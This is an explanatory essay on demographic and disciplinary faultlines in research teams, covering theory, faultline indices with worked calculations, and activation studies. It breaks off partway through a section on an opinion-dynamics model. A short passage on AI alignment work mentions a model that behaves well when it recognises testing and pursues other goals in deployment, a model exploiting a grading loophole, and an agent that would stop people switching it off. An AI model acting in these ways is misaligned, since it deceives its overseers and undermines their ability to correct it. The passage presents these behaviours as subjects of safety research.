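# How demographic and disciplinary faultlines divide growing research teams

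## What a faultline is

A faultline is a line along which a team could split because several of its members' attributes coincide. These attributes can include discipline, office, age, nationality, date of hire or anything else on which colleagues differ. Two management scholars, Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan, introduced the idea in 1998 in *Demographic Diversity and Faultlines*. They took the name from geology, where a fault can lie still for a very long time but marks where the ground would give way. Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues (2024) pooled 168 studies of 24,953 teams in *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature*.

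### Two teams with the same mix

Two hypothetical four-person research teams each have two theorists and two experimenters, with two members in London and two in Boston. In the stacked team, both theorists work in London and both experimenters work in Boston, so the split by discipline is also the split by location. In the crossed team, each office has one theorist and one experimenter.

Measuring diversity one attribute at a time gives these teams the same score, because each is split evenly by discipline and by office. Adding up the attributes shared by each of the six pairs in a four-person team also gives the same total. In the stacked team, two pairs share both discipline and office and the other four share neither, for a total of four shared attributes. In the crossed team, two pairs share only a discipline, two share only an office and two share neither, which also totals four.

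So the two teams have the same amount of similarity, and only its arrangement differs. Everyone in the stacked team has one colleague who shares both their field and their office, and two who share neither. Everyone in the crossed team has one colleague in the same field, another in the same office, and one who shares neither. If the theorists want to spend the next quarter on a proof and the experimenters want to run an experiment, the stacked team's disagreement is also between two cities, and each side can discuss it over lunch without hearing the other's reply. In the crossed team, a theorist and an experimenter eat lunch together in each office, so both views are heard there.

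Some evidence suggests that offices can matter in this way. Polzer, Crisp and Jarvenpaa (2006), in *Extending the Faultline Model to Geographically Dispersed Teams*, studied 45 teams of graduate students from 14 schools in ten countries and found that faultlines based on location raised conflict and lowered trust. These faultlines were stronger when a team was split equally between two places and when the people in each place shared a nationality. Such a team resembles the stacked team. But the members were students, and the attribute that coincided with location was nationality, so the study supports the example's point about offices better than its point about disciplines.

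### Lau and Murnighan's argument

Lau and Murnighan set out to explain why research on diversity kept contradicting itself. According to *Do faultlines hurt or help?* (Bezrukova, Jehn and colleagues, 2005), reviews of the field had found extremely mixed results. Researchers who found that diversity did harm pointed to the conflict that arises when people see each other as different, while those who found benefits pointed to the wider range of perspectives that a mixed group can draw on.

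Lau and Murnighan argued that you can learn little from the amount of difference in a group until you know how the differences line up. If they're right, the contradictory findings are less surprising, because there is no particular reason to expect a consistent effect when a study gives the same diversity score to a stacked team, whose differences line up, and a crossed team, whose differences cut across each other.

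Faultline strength is how closely the differences among a group's members line up. It depends on how many attributes members can notice in one another and how closely those attributes coincide, and therefore on how few subgroups would form and how alike the people in each would be. Bezrukova and colleagues' example of a strong faultline is a group of two white men aged 21 and two black women aged 50. Dividing this group by gender, race or age produces the same two pairs. Their example of a weak faultline is a group of a 21-year-old Asian woman, a 21-year-old white man, a 25-year-old black woman and a 25-year-old Native American man. This group could divide by gender or by age, but the two divisions would produce different pairs. Researchers have since built several numerical indices of faultline strength.

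Faultline strength does not rise steadily with diversity. Four theorists of the same age in the same office have no faultline because they do not differ in discipline, age or office. A team of four people from four disciplines, four offices and four countries is as diverse on those attributes as it can be, but it has hardly any faultline either, because no two members share any of them. A strong faultline needs members who differ enough to form subgroups but are alike enough that each subgroup has more than one person. Making a uniform team more diverse can therefore strengthen a faultline for a while and then weaken it.

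Group size matters too, partly for arithmetic reasons. A team of three can't split in two without leaving someone alone, but a team of four can form two pairs. In a larger team each side has more members, so even a minority can keep up its own conversations. But disciplines and offices are also less likely to align by chance as teams grow. If a four-person team has two members from each discipline, and chance decides which two work in London, discipline and office will align perfectly one time in three. For ten people, with five in each discipline and five in each office, the chance falls to one in 126. A small team can therefore have a perfect faultline by chance, while one in a large team probably results from somebody's decisions, such as putting all the new experimenters in the new office.

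Lau and Murnighan also expected demographic attributes to matter most when a group is new, because members know little else about each other. As members work together, they learn about each other's personalities, values and skills, which can come to matter more than demographics.

Zhang and Chen (2023) roughly check this in *How Surface-Level and Deep-Level Faultlines Influence Team Performance through Subgroup Formation*, using a pool of 96 studies. In teams that existed for less than a year, faultlines in readily visible attributes had a correlation of 0.254 with the subgroups that members reported. In longer-lived teams, the correlation was 0.083, too small to distinguish from zero. Lau and Murnighan would have expected this difference, but it comes from comparing different teams, not from following the same teams as they aged. The short-lived set also includes student teams on university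 courses, which differ from standing work groups in more than their age.

### Why people would take sides

Faultline researchers use two older ideas from social psychology to explain why people who happen to share two attributes would behave as a subgroup.

One is social categorisation, in which people sort themselves and others into categories and then favour their own. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Henri Tajfel and his colleagues began around 1970. *Minimal Group Effect* (Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas) describes the original design. The experimenters asked 14- and 15-year-olds to guess the number of dots on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They then told each participant privately which group he or she belonged to, supposedly based on those answers but actually at random. Next, the participants divided money between other people,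 whom they knew only by a code number and a group, and never awarded any to themselves. They favoured their own group. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) adds that participants would accept less money for their own group if this put it further ahead of the other one, although fairness also influenced their choices. *Minimal Group Effect* cites a 2025 study that found the same favouritism, in varying degrees, in all 20 countries it covered. Awarding money to a code number is very different from writing a paper with someone, but "theorist" and "the London office" are much more meaningful labels than a supposed taste for Klee, and in the stacked team both labels divide the members in the same way.

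The other idea is that people are attracted to those similar to them, which doesn't depend on labels. A theorist may enjoy talking to another theorist because they agree about which problems are interesting. Psychologists have disagreed about why similarity has this effect. *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect* (Montoya and Horton, 2013) used 240 laboratory studies to compare two explanations. One, proposed by Donn Byrne, is that agreement is itself rewarding. The other is that people treat similarity as information about what somebody is like. The consequence for a team is much the same under either explanation. People talk more to similar colleagues, the ties among them strengthen, and the team eventually forms clusters that nobody planned.

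Categorisation can produce favouritism without attraction between similar people. Tajfel and Turner describe a version of the experiment in which the researchers made it explicit that they were assigning people to groups at random. Members had no reason to think they had anything in common, yet they still favoured their own group. The random label produced more discrimination than known similarities between individuals did when they were not divided into groups. The two processes are much harder to separate in a working team, because colleagues who share a label usually do resemble each other.

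### Kinds of faultline and kinds of attribute

A dormant faultline exists in the team's composition, whether or not anyone perceives it. A faultline is activated when members perceive it as an actual division into subgroups. Jehn and Bezrukova (2010) built their studies on this distinction in *The faultline activation process and the effects of activated faultlines*. The two kinds of faultline require different evidence. The stacked team has a dormant faultline from its first day, and an outsider could find it from the staff list. To learn whether the faultline is active, the outsider would have to ask the members, who might think of themselves as one team working across time zones. A difference in what members feel entitled to can activate a faultline.

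Researchers also classify the attributes that make up a faultline. Surface-level attributes are easy to observe, while people learn deep-level attributes only by working together. Separately, social attributes concern a person's social category or personal outlook, and task attributes bear on the work. Every attribute gets a place on both scales, and Zhang and Chen's examples fill all four combinations:

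| | Social | Task |
|---|---|---|
| **Surface-level** | gender, age, race, nationality | education, functional background, tenure |
| **Deep-level** | personality, cultural orientation, values about relationships | decision-making style, commitment to the goal, how meaningful the task seems |

Some attributes are hard to classify. Bezrukova and colleagues describe education and tenure as non-visible, while Zhang and Chen count them as surface-level. Zhang and Chen's choice seems more natural for research groups, because a group's web page usually lists everyone's doctorate. Office location is also hard to place, because it is easy to observe but is neither a social category nor a skill.

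Social attributes are worth separating from task attributes because the two might affect a team quite differently. Bezrukova and colleagues argue that age, race and gender invite stereotypes that have nothing to do with the job. Differences in training or experience bring different knowledge, and colleagues half expect someone with another background to see a problem differently. On this view, a division along task lines could even be useful.

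### Three kinds of alignment work

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It includes three kinds of work that require different training and daily routines.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained model. They might record a language model's internal activity while it processes true and false statements, and look for a pattern that distinguishes them. Evaluation researchers test what models do and can do. They might give a model a programming task with a loophole in its automatic marking, then count how often the model uses the loophole instead of solving the task. Theory researchers work with mathematics and argument, often about systems that nobody has built yet. They typically ask questions such as when an agent with a fixed goal would have reason to stop people from switching it off.

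A threat model is an account of how an AI system would come to cause harm, and it determines which research looks useful. For example, a model might learn to recognise when people are testing it, behave well during tests, and pursue something else once it is in use. A researcher who expects this has reason to distrust a clean test result, and to want either a test the model can't recognise or a way to read its internal reasoning. A researcher who mainly worries that an obedient model will help somebody build a weapon has less need of either, and will want to know what the model can do when asked.

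In the table's terms, a researcher's method is a surface-level task attribute, which a job title or publication list normally reveals. A threat model is a belief about what the work is for. It is a deep-level task attribute, and two people can share an office for some time before they discover they disagree about it. Method and threat model could coincide across a group of researchers, as discipline and office do in the stacked team, or they could cross.

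## How faultline strength is measured

Measuring whether attributes coincide across a group requires a formula that turns a staff list into a number. Lau and Murnighan did not give one. Researchers have since proposed about ten, and which of two teams comes out as more divided sometimes depends on the formula used.

### Fau, the share of variation that a split explains

Thatcher, Jehn and Zanutto (2003) proposed the most widely used index, Fau, in *Cracks in Diversity Research*. The calculation divides a team into two subgroups in every possible way. For each division, it works out how much of the total variation in members' attributes lies between the subgroups and how much remains inside them. Fau is the largest share that any division puts between the subgroups:

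Fau = max over all splits of [ Σⱼ Σₖ nₖ (x̄ⱼₖ − x̄ⱼ)² ] / [ Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)² ]

Here xᵢⱼ is member i's value on attribute j, x̄ⱼ is the team's average on that attribute, x̄ⱼₖ is subgroup k's average, and nₖ is that subgroup's size. The denominator adds up every member's squared distance from the team average. The numerator does the same after replacing each member's values with their subgroup's averages. If the members within each subgroup are identical, the replacement changes nothing, so Fau is 1.

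For example, in the stacked and crossed teams, a theorist scores 1 and an experimenter 0, while London scores 1 and Boston 0. Both teams average 0.5 on both attributes, so each team's eight values all differ from their average by 0.5. The squared differences are 0.25 each and add up to 2.0, which is the denominator for both teams. Four people can split into two groups in seven ways, three of which form two pairs and four of which leave one person alone.

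In the stacked team, the best split separates London from Boston. The London pair averages 1 on both attributes and the Boston pair averages 0 on both. The numerator is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) for London plus the same for Boston, for a total of 2.0, so Fau is 1.0.

In the crossed team, splitting by discipline puts the two theorists together. They average 1 on discipline but 0.5 on office, because one works in each city. The experimenters average 0 and 0.5. Office contributes nothing to the numerator, which is 2 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.0, so the split explains half the variation. Splitting by office also explains half. The third way of forming pairs explains none, and separating one person from the other three explains a third. Fau is therefore 0.5.

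The crossed team scores 0.5 even though its attributes don't line up at all, because Fau reports the best split. A split along any one attribute explains all the variation in that attribute, which here is half the total. The lowest possible score depends on how many attributes the analyst includes. Fau would be 0.33 for eight people who had every combination of three yes/no attributes, and also for four people who all differed from one another on every attribute. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean no alignment in a study of two attributes and quite a lot of alignment in a study of five, which makes raw scores hard to compare across studies.

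Fau is also 1.0 for a team of three theorists in London and one experimenter in Boston, even though the experimenter, who may well feel isolated, has nobody to form a subgroup with.

Splits are restricted to two subgroups partly to save computing time. Ten people can be split into two subgroups in 511 ways, but there are 115,975 ways to split them if any number of subgroups is allowed. Bahargam, Golshan and colleagues (2018), in *A Team-Formation Algorithm for Faultline Minimization*, point out a more basic obstacle. If the number of subgroups could vary, the best split would always put each person in a subgroup of one. There would then be no variation inside the subgroups, so every team whose members differed at all would score 1.

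### Average silhouette width

Meyer and Glenz (2013), in *Team faultline measures*, proposed an index that avoids this problem. Average silhouette width (ASW) comes from cluster analysis, a family of methods for sorting similar items into groups. It starts by asking how well each member fits their own subgroup:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

In this formula, a is the member's average distance from the others in their subgroup, and b is the smallest of their average distances from the other subgroups. The result, s, is the member's silhouette, which ranges from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that the member is much closer to their own subgroup than to any other, and a negative value means that they are closer to another subgroup. ASW is the average silhouette across the team.

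To find the subgroups, the procedure first puts each member in a subgroup of one and repeatedly merges the two most similar subgroups until everyone is in one group. It does this under two rules for what counts as most similar, which gives two candidate divisions for each possible number of subgroups. Next, it calculates the ASW of every candidate. Finally, it tries moving individuals between subgroups, keeps the move that raises the ASW most, and repeats until no move helps. The highest ASW across all the candidates is the team's faultline strength.

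Researchers can use ASW to find more than two subgroups because dividing people further doesn't automatically raise the score. Suppose the procedure splits four nearly identical members into two pairs. Each member now has a neighbouring subgroup of people just like them, so b falls to about the size of a and their silhouettes drop towards zero.

The stacked team scores 1.0 on ASW, as it does on Fau, but the crossed team scores only 0.17. In the crossed team, two people who share one attribute are 1 apart, and two who share neither are √2, or about 1.41, apart. When the team splits by discipline, each member is 1 from their partner and an average of 1.21 from the other pair, so the silhouette is (1.21 − 1) / 1.21, or 0.17. For this team, ASW is much closer than Fau to the zero you might have expected.

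In the documentation for a software package that computes these indices, Meyer (2023) applies them to two example teams of six. The first consists of three pairs: two women aged 22 and 23 from ethnic group A, two men aged 39 and 42 from group B, and two men aged 51 and 57 from group C. The second has four women and two men, aged 18 to 50, from four ethnic groups. A difference in gender or ethnicity counts as 1, and each year of age difference counts as 0.1.

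The 22-year-old woman differs from her partner only by a year in age, so her distance from her partner, a, is 0.1. Her nearest other subgroup is the pair of men in group B. She differs from them by 17 and 20 years in age, and from both in gender and ethnicity, so her distances are √(1.7² + 1 + 1) = 2.21 and √(2.0² + 1 + 1) = 2.45. Their average, b, is 2.33, and her silhouette is (2.33 − 0.1) / 2.33 = 0.957. The 51-year-old man has the lowest silhouette in her team, 0.59, because he is six years apart in age from his partner but only nine years from one of the men in group B.

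The team of three pairs scores 0.81 overall, with three subgroups, and the mixed team scores 0.33, with two. Fau gives 0.77 and 0.55, which ranks the teams in the same order, but it has to put all four men in one subgroup, although they are up to 18 years apart and come from two ethnic groups. Meyer advises against Fau for any team that could have more than two subgroups.

That advice seems right for this team, but much of the case for ASW comes from the people who designed it. Meyer and Glenz compared it with other measures in the paper that introduced it, and both also co-wrote *Faultlines and subgroups* (Meyer, Rico and colleagues, 2014), a measurement guide that compares algorithms for finding subgroups.

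### What the analyst has to choose

To calculate Fau or ASW, the analyst must put different attributes on a common scale, deciding, for example, how many years of age equal a difference in gender or how many months in the job equal a different doctorate. Under the usual weights, which Thatcher, Jehn and Zanutto used, a ten-year age difference counts the same as a difference in gender or a difference in ethnicity. Meyer calls these weights arbitrary.

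Fau can depend heavily on how the analyst weights the attributes. If an analyst doubles the weight on discipline in the crossed team, the variation due to discipline quadruples, because Fau squares the distances. Splitting by discipline then explains four fifths of the total variation, and Fau rises from 0.5 to 0.8 even though everyone's office and field are unchanged. The stacked team stays at 1.0 whatever the weights, because its attributes coincide perfectly. The choice of weights therefore distorts Fau most in teams with partial alignment, which probably includes most real teams.

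A common alternative is to divide each numerical attribute by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. When Meyer does this, the mixed team's ASW barely changes, from 0.33 to 0.34, but a 33-year-old woman moves from a subgroup with the two men to one with the other three women. Her silhouette was −0.10 before the change, so she already fitted poorly with the men. A researcher who only wanted the team's score could ignore her move, but one studying whether subgroups talked to each other would now count different conversations as being between subgroups.

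Rescaling is also a form of weighting, with weights that depend on the sample. A ten-year age difference will count for more in a company where nearly everyone is under 35 than in one where ages run from 20 to 65.

When attributes are correlated, the analyst must also choose whether to correct for the correlation. Meyer gives the same twelve people tenures that correlate with their ages at 0.82. If the analyst ignores this correlation, the team of three pairs has the stronger faultline, with an ASW of 0.78 against 0.47 for the mixed team. Correcting for it with Mahalanobis distance reverses the order, because the team of three pairs falls to 0.34 while the mixed team stays at 0.47. Each team now has four subgroups, two of which contain only one person.

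The argument for the correction is that older people have usually had more time to build up tenure, so counting both age and tenure counts much the same difference twice. But the correction also discounts some of the overlap between attributes that the index is meant to measure. If the oldest people in a laboratory are also its founders, their colleagues may well see a division between founders and newcomers, whether or not age and tenure go together in the wider workforce. The correction makes most sense when a researcher can estimate the usual correlation from many teams, and twelve people in two teams are too few for that.

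### Other indices

Meyer's page also reports what the other indices give for the same two teams:

| Index | Mixed team | Team of three pairs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fau | 0.55 | 0.77 | allows only two subgroups |
| Fau × distance | 9.20 | 19.20 | allows only two subgroups and has no upper limit |
| ASW | 0.33 | 0.81 | slow to compute for large teams |
| Subgroup strength | 0.71 | 1.00 | does not identify the subgroups |
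| FLS | 0.05 | 0.60 | accepts only categories |
| PMD | 0.22 | 0.34 | accepts only categories |
| Product of correlations | 0.993 | 0.989 | can be zero because of one unrelated pair of attributes |
| Latent class analysis | no result | no result | often fails on small, uniform subgroups |

*Fau × distance* takes account of how far apart the subgroups are. Bezrukova and colleagues wanted to distinguish a team whose members are 21 and 25 from one whose members are 21 and 50. Zanutto, Bezrukova and Jehn developed the measure further in *Revisiting faultline conceptualization* (2011). Meyer discourages its use because Fau already contains the distances between members, but this reason doesn't quite hold for perfectly divided teams. Fau and ASW are both 1.0 on age for a team with two people of 21 and two of 25, and also for a team with two of 21 and two of 50, so neither index would show any extra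 division caused by the larger age gap.

*Subgroup strength*, which Gibson and Vermeulen proposed in 2003, is the standard deviation, across all pairs of members, of the number of attributes each pair shares. The stacked and crossed teams both have a total of four shared attributes, but the stacked team's are concentrated in two pairs, so its subgroup strength is 0.94, compared with 0.47 for the crossed team. This simple calculation detects the alignment, but identifying who is on each side requires another method.

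*FLS*, from Shaw, and *PMD*, from Trezzini, work only with categories, so an analyst has to sort ages into bands. This can easily go wrong. Meyer's example has a woman of 44 in a band labelled "40 to 50" and a woman of 40 in one labelled "40 to 49". This looks like a typing error, but the software will treat two very similar colleagues as different in age.

The *product of correlations* measures how well each attribute predicts the others. Van Knippenberg and colleagues used it in 2011, and Meyer knows of no use outside that original work. One unrelated pair of attributes can reduce the whole product to zero, however closely the others coincide. In this example the index is too high instead, giving both teams nearly the maximum score and the mixed team a slightly higher one.

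*Latent class analysis* fits several statistical models, each with a different number of hidden groups, and keeps the one that best balances fit against complexity. Lawrence and Zyphur (2011), in *Identifying Organizational Faultlines with Latent Class Cluster Analysis*, adopted it because existing indices worked only for small groups and two or three attributes. So its failure on two teams of six isn't very surprising, and it may still suit a department of several hundred people.

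### Conflict triangles

Most indices assess a team that already exists. Bahargam and colleagues wanted to divide a large pool of people into teams with weak faultlines, which requires a score that a computer can update quickly each time it moves someone between teams.

Their measure counts conflict triangles, which are sets of three people in which two share an attribute and the third does not. A team whose members are all alike or all different has no such triangles and scores zero. For each value of an attribute, the number of triangles is the number of pairs who share that value multiplied by the number of people who don't. In the stacked team, the two theorists form a triangle with each of the two experimenters, and the two experimenters form one with each theorist, so discipline produces four triangles. The measure then weights each triangle by the share of attributes on which it appears.

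This proportional rule has a serious flaw, which is that it does not measure whether the attributes coincide. The stacked team has four triangles that appear on both attributes, so each counts fully and the score is 4. The crossed team has four triangles for discipline and four different ones for office. Each of these eight appears on only one of the two attributes and counts for half, so the score is also 4. The scores match because the basic measure is the average number of triangles per attribute.

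Bahargam and colleagues also describe a more general version, in which the penalty for a triangle can rise by more with each additional attribute on which it appears. If the penalty were the square of the number of attributes, for example, the stacked team would score 16 and the crossed team 8. This version does measure alignment if the penalty rises steeply enough. The researchers suggest learning the penalties from the results of past teams.

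Bahargam and colleagues proved that no efficient method can guarantee the best division of a pool into teams, unless a widely held belief in computer science is false. Their algorithm therefore starts with random teams and reassigns people until the score stops improving. The algorithm produced lower scores than two simpler methods on three large datasets about real people, and it divided 1,600 people into teams of five in under two minutes.

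They also compared the basic measure with others on 85 teams of graduate students in an analytics course. Its correlation with the grade for a semester-long project was −0.21, against −0.23 for subgroup strength and −0.04 for ASW. For members' satisfaction, the correlations were −0.26, −0.34 and 0.02. A correlation of −0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in grades, and with 85 teams it is close to what chance could produce, though Bahargam and colleagues call the association strong. Because the basic measure ignores alignment, the result could also reflect the mix of students on each attribute separately. Subgroup strength responds to alignment and had slightly stronger correlations, so ASW's near-zero correlations are harder to discount. The teams already existed, so the results can't establish that students would do better in teams built by the algorithm.

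### Which attributes matter to the members

None of these formulas determines which attributes an analyst should include. If one person in each office of the stacked team cycles to work and the other takes the train, adding commuting as a third attribute lowers Fau from 1.0 to 0.67, even though the division between London and Boston hasn't changed. Leaving out an attribute that members care about can be just as misleading. If the experimenters in the crossed team share a threat model that the theorists reject, an index based on discipline and office will miss the strongest division in the team.

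Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *The consequences of nationality and educational faultlines for project teams*, suggest that some of the field's inconsistent findings might arise because earlier studies generally treated all attributes as equally important. They recommend working out which attributes are salient in a particular setting before calculating faultline strength.

One way to measure faultline strength is to ask people whom they would like to work with. In another paper called *Team Faultline Measures*, Bahmani, Semnani-Azad and colleagues (2018) showed 269 online workers descriptions of eight potential teammates and had them choose four. Older participants preferred older teammates, South Asian participants preferred South Asian ones, and participants with more education preferred graduates. Bahmani and colleagues emphasise age, but the coefficients for ethnicity (0.44) and education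 (0.50) were about as large as the biggest one for age (0.49). Participants were also choosing among strangers and knew little about them except their demographics.

Another way is to check which attributes are associated with results. When Bahargam and colleagues counted conflict triangles separately for each attribute, divisions by country, current degree and undergraduate subject were associated with lower grades, while divisions by gender had almost no relation to grades. An instructor could use this to decide which attributes to balance in next year's teams. But we can't conclude that gender would be unimportant in another course, let alone in a laboratory.

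Researchers can also check an index against members' own reports of subgroups. In a pilot study, Bahmani and colleagues had 97 management students negotiate in teams of four and then asked whether their team had split into subgroups. They calculated faultline strength with different weights for gender, age and ethnicity. When age had a weight of 1 and the others 0.4, students in teams with a higher ASW reported more of a split, with a coefficient of 1.98. Lowering the other two weights to 0.1 reversed the relationship, with a coefficient of −2.28. With the usual weights, none of the three indices was clearly related to the reported splits.

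These particular numbers are somewhat suspect. The study tested 33 combinations of index and weights on only about 24 teams. Standardised coefficients normally lie between −1 and 1. Larger ones usually appear when an analyst puts several nearly identical predictors into one regression, where the overlap alone can give them opposite signs. Even a more careful analysis would have to justify its weights.

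Two studies of workplace teams also found that computed faultlines predicted team outcomes poorly. Straube and Kauffeld (2021), in *Working Across Faultlines*, recorded 29 real meetings and measured how much of the talk crossed between the subgroups implied by members' attributes. They adjusted for opportunity, because some talk will cross the divide without any effort. In a team of two pairs, for example, four of the six possible two-person conversations do. The strength of faultlines based on work-related attributes had no effect on how much information the subgroups exchanged. Tiede, Schultheis and Meyer (2021), in *Subgroup Splits in Diverse Work Teams*, found that the subgroups members perceived affected their identification with the team and their emotional exhaustion, while demographic faultlines did not. Meyer is also one of the two designers of ASW.

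## How a potential division becomes an actual one

Faultlines seem to do harm mainly when they become active. In the studies that Thatcher and colleagues pooled, dormant faultlines had no direct relation to team performance, and their negative effects depended on whether they were activated.

### From noticing a difference to taking sides

Most differences between colleagues never matter. *Structuring reality through the faultlines lens* (Antino, Rico and Thatcher, 2018) describes three conditions that make an attribute salient, so that people start sorting each other by it. The attribute has to match actual differences between members, mean something in their setting, and come to mind easily. In a research team, discipline readily meets all three. Theorists and experimenters work differently, the difference bears on what the team should do next, and job titles remind everyone of it. Left-handedness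 is also a real difference, but it fails the second condition because it doesn't indicate which project someone will support.

An event can make an attribute more salient. Suppose the stacked team learns that it can afford only one of the proof and the experiment next quarter. People had mainly used a colleague's location to decide when to call, but now they also use it to guess which project the colleague wants. A theorist in London may start to assume that both people in Boston are against her, even though one of them hasn't yet given an opinion.

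She then takes her worries to the other theorist, who sits nearby and probably agrees with her. The two talk more to each other and call Boston less. Fradera (2011), in *Why do subgroups emerge?*, describes subgroups as creating barriers that impede the flow of information, through confusion or outright hostility. Here confusion would be enough, and the theorists are now less likely to find out if one of the experimenters privately doubts that the experiment will work.

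Finally, people start to interpret individual disagreements as disagreements between subgroups. When an experimenter points out a gap in a draft proof, for example, the theorists hear it as the Boston group's opinion of theory. The theorist who didn't write the draft feels he should defend it, and the other experimenter feels she should defend the criticism, so a disagreement between two people now involves all four.

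Hostile behaviour can start this process, but it isn't necessary. Chrobot-Mason, Ruderman and colleagues (2009), in *The Challenge of Leading on Unstable Ground*, studied events that had activated faultlines between social identity groups, including 99 events in the second of their two studies. Their list of triggers includes both humiliating actions and simple contact between the groups. Because they studied events that had activated a faultline, their results don't show how often similar events happen without activating one. People from different groups meet at work all the time, presumably without trouble in most cases.

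### When members report subgroups

Jehn and Bezrukova proposed that whether a dormant faultline becomes active depends on the group's "entitlement configuration", or how members' feelings about what they deserve are distributed across the group. For example, both theorists might feel that theorists should choose the team's problems, while both experimenters feel that the people who run the experiments should. Their feelings of entitlement would then follow the existing division between the offices. If one person in each office felt entitled to lead, there would still be a rivalry, but it would be between two individuals.

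Three studies examined activated faultlines. The first checked whether a questionnaire was a sound measure of them and how its results related to other group processes. The other two tested hypotheses about the effects of activation. Groups with activated faultlines were more likely to form coalitions, had more conflict, were less satisfied and performed worse than groups whose faultlines stayed dormant. The links to coalitions and conflict were weaker when members identified strongly with the whole group.

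All the groups had some demographic basis for splitting, so this comparison is more informative than one between demographically divided and undivided groups. It suggests that members' perception of a division matters, as well as the division itself.

Antino and colleagues took their questions about perceived subgroups from Jehn and Bezrukova. Team members rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I noticed that my team split into different subgroups based on age", and answered the same question about gender, educational background and time in the organisation.

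One problem with this method is that an argument can itself make people notice subgroups. If the theorists and experimenters argue over who should be first author, they will probably agree with a statement that the team has split, even if nobody thought so the week before. A correlation between perceived subgroups and conflict then partly reflects the effect of earlier conflict on people's perceptions. Measuring the perceived split first and the conflict later helps.

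### Unfairness and conflict over status

Antino and colleagues ran four surveys, six weeks apart, of teams in a Spanish organisation that provides psychological services and social rehabilitation. The organisation's social workers, psychologists, sociologists and educators work together. Team members reported perceived subgroups in the first survey, how fairly teammates treated each other in the second, and conflict over status in the third. In the fourth, supervisors rated each team's performance. The final sample was 271 employees in 41 teams of four to nine people.

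They expected perceived subgroups to cause trouble because people compare their own subgroup's standing with the other's. Sometimes it isn't clear who ranks higher. In one of their examples, a team consists of long-serving women and newly arrived men, with engineers and administrative assistants in both subgroups. If members thought only about job function, the engineers would clearly rank higher. But if they divide the team by sex and tenure, each subgroup has one attribute that people tend to associate with high status and one with low status, so each can feel that it deserves more respect than it gets. In other teams the ranking is clear but members consider it illegitimate, as when men in a male-dominated industry get credit for competence that women have to prove.

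Antino and colleagues argue that once a faultline is active, people who are unhappy with their subgroup's standing are unlikely to succeed in joining the other subgroup or finding something else to be proud of. The other subgroup would have to accept the newcomer as an equal, and the whole low-status subgroup would have to agree on a new source of pride. That leaves competition over rank, which is especially unpleasant because one side can move up only if the other moves down, whereas a disagreement about a task can leave everyone better informed.

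The researchers measured activated faultlines using four attributes: age, gender, education and tenure. For each one, they calculated how closely the other three lined up with it and multiplied this by how far members perceived a split along that attribute. They then averaged the four results. An alignment that members notice therefore counts for more than an equally close one that they don't. This partly solves the problem of choosing which attributes matter, because members' answers determine the weights. The researchers still had to choose the four attributes, which they did partly through interviews. In these, staff said that teams often gave more weight to the opinions of people who had been there longer.

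Teams with stronger activated faultlines scored lower on fairness (a correlation of −0.55), had more status conflict (0.49), and got worse ratings from their supervisors (−0.48). The pattern fits a chain in which perceived subgroups make people feel unfairly treated, this leads to status conflict, and the conflict damages the work. Once the analysis included fairness, activated faultlines had no clear relation to status conflict. When the analysis included all three, only status conflict had a clear relation to performance. The analysis also adjusted for diversity, team size, the complexity of the work and other kinds of conflict. The link from perceived subgroups to unfairness was weaker in teams with clear roles.

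I trust the direction of these results more than their size. The researchers estimate that the full chain accounts for 29% of the total relation between activated faultlines and performance, but the confidence interval runs from 6% to 166%. They ran the surveys in the same order as the steps in the chain, but measured each main variable only once, so members who already felt their team was unfair at the first survey could have reported subgroups because of it.

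The answers about subgroups are also odd for a study of activated faultlines, because members mostly disagreed that their teams had split at all. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), the average was 2.05 for a split by education, 1.87 for tenure, 1.36 for age and 1.31 for gender. Teammates also didn't agree much with each other, since team membership accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in answers. The definition doesn't specify how many members have to perceive a division, so it isn't obvious whether a faultline is active when two people in a team of seven see a division and the other five don't.

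Faultlines may not make every step in the process worse. In an interview with Social Science Space, researchers who had studied injustice at work said that the link between injustice and conflict was weaker in groups with faultlines. This doesn't strictly contradict Antino and colleagues, who argue that activated faultlines make people feel more unfairly treated, but not that each injustice then causes a bigger fight.

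### How opinions can come to follow demographic lines

In the stacked team, the theorists and experimenters disagreed about the next project from the start. Lau and Murnighan assumed more generally that demographically similar people tend to hold similar opinions before they meet, and that talking to each other gives them new arguments for what they already believe. Andreas Flache and Michael Mäs, sociologists at the University of Groningen, wanted to know whether a team could polarise along demographic lines without this initial similarity of opinion. In *How to get the timing right* (2008), they use a computer model in which opinions are initially unrelated to demographics.

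The model combines four mechanisms:

- *Homophily*: the more similar two people are, the more they like each other.
- *Heterophobia*: people who differ by more than a certain amount dislike each other.
- *Influence*: people move towards the opinions of those they like.
- *Rejection*: people move away from the opinions of those they dislike.

The simulated team has 20 members, or agents. Each has three demographic attributes, with values of −1 or +1 that never change, and four opinions, which start at random points between −1 and +1. How agent i feels about agent j depends on how far apart they are on all seven:

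wᵢⱼ = 1 − (sum of demographic differences + sum of opinion differences) / 7

A weight of 1 means two agents are identical and like each other as much as possible, and −1 means they are opposites in every respect. The weight is 0 when their average distance is 1, half the greatest possible.

At each step, the computer picks one agent at random. With equal probability, it then either recalculates how that agent feels about everyone else or updates all four of that agent's opinions. Twenty steps make a round, so on average each agent gets one turn per round. When an opinion aᵢ changes, it does so by

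Δaᵢ = (1 / 2C) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (aⱼ − aᵢ)

where C is the number of agents in contact with agent i, which is 19 if everybody can talk to everybody. A positive weight pulls agent i towards agent j's opinion and a negative weight pushes agent i away. A further adjustment makes the changes smaller as opinions approach the end of the scale, so that they can't go past it.

You can see from the first formula why demographics come to matter. Two random opinions between −1 and +1 differ by two thirds on average, so four of them add up to about 2.67. Each demographic difference adds another 2. The typical feeling between two agents at the start is therefore:

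| Number of demographic differences | Typical starting weight |
|---|---|
| none | 0.62 |
| one | 0.33 |
| two | 0.05 |
| three | −0.24 |

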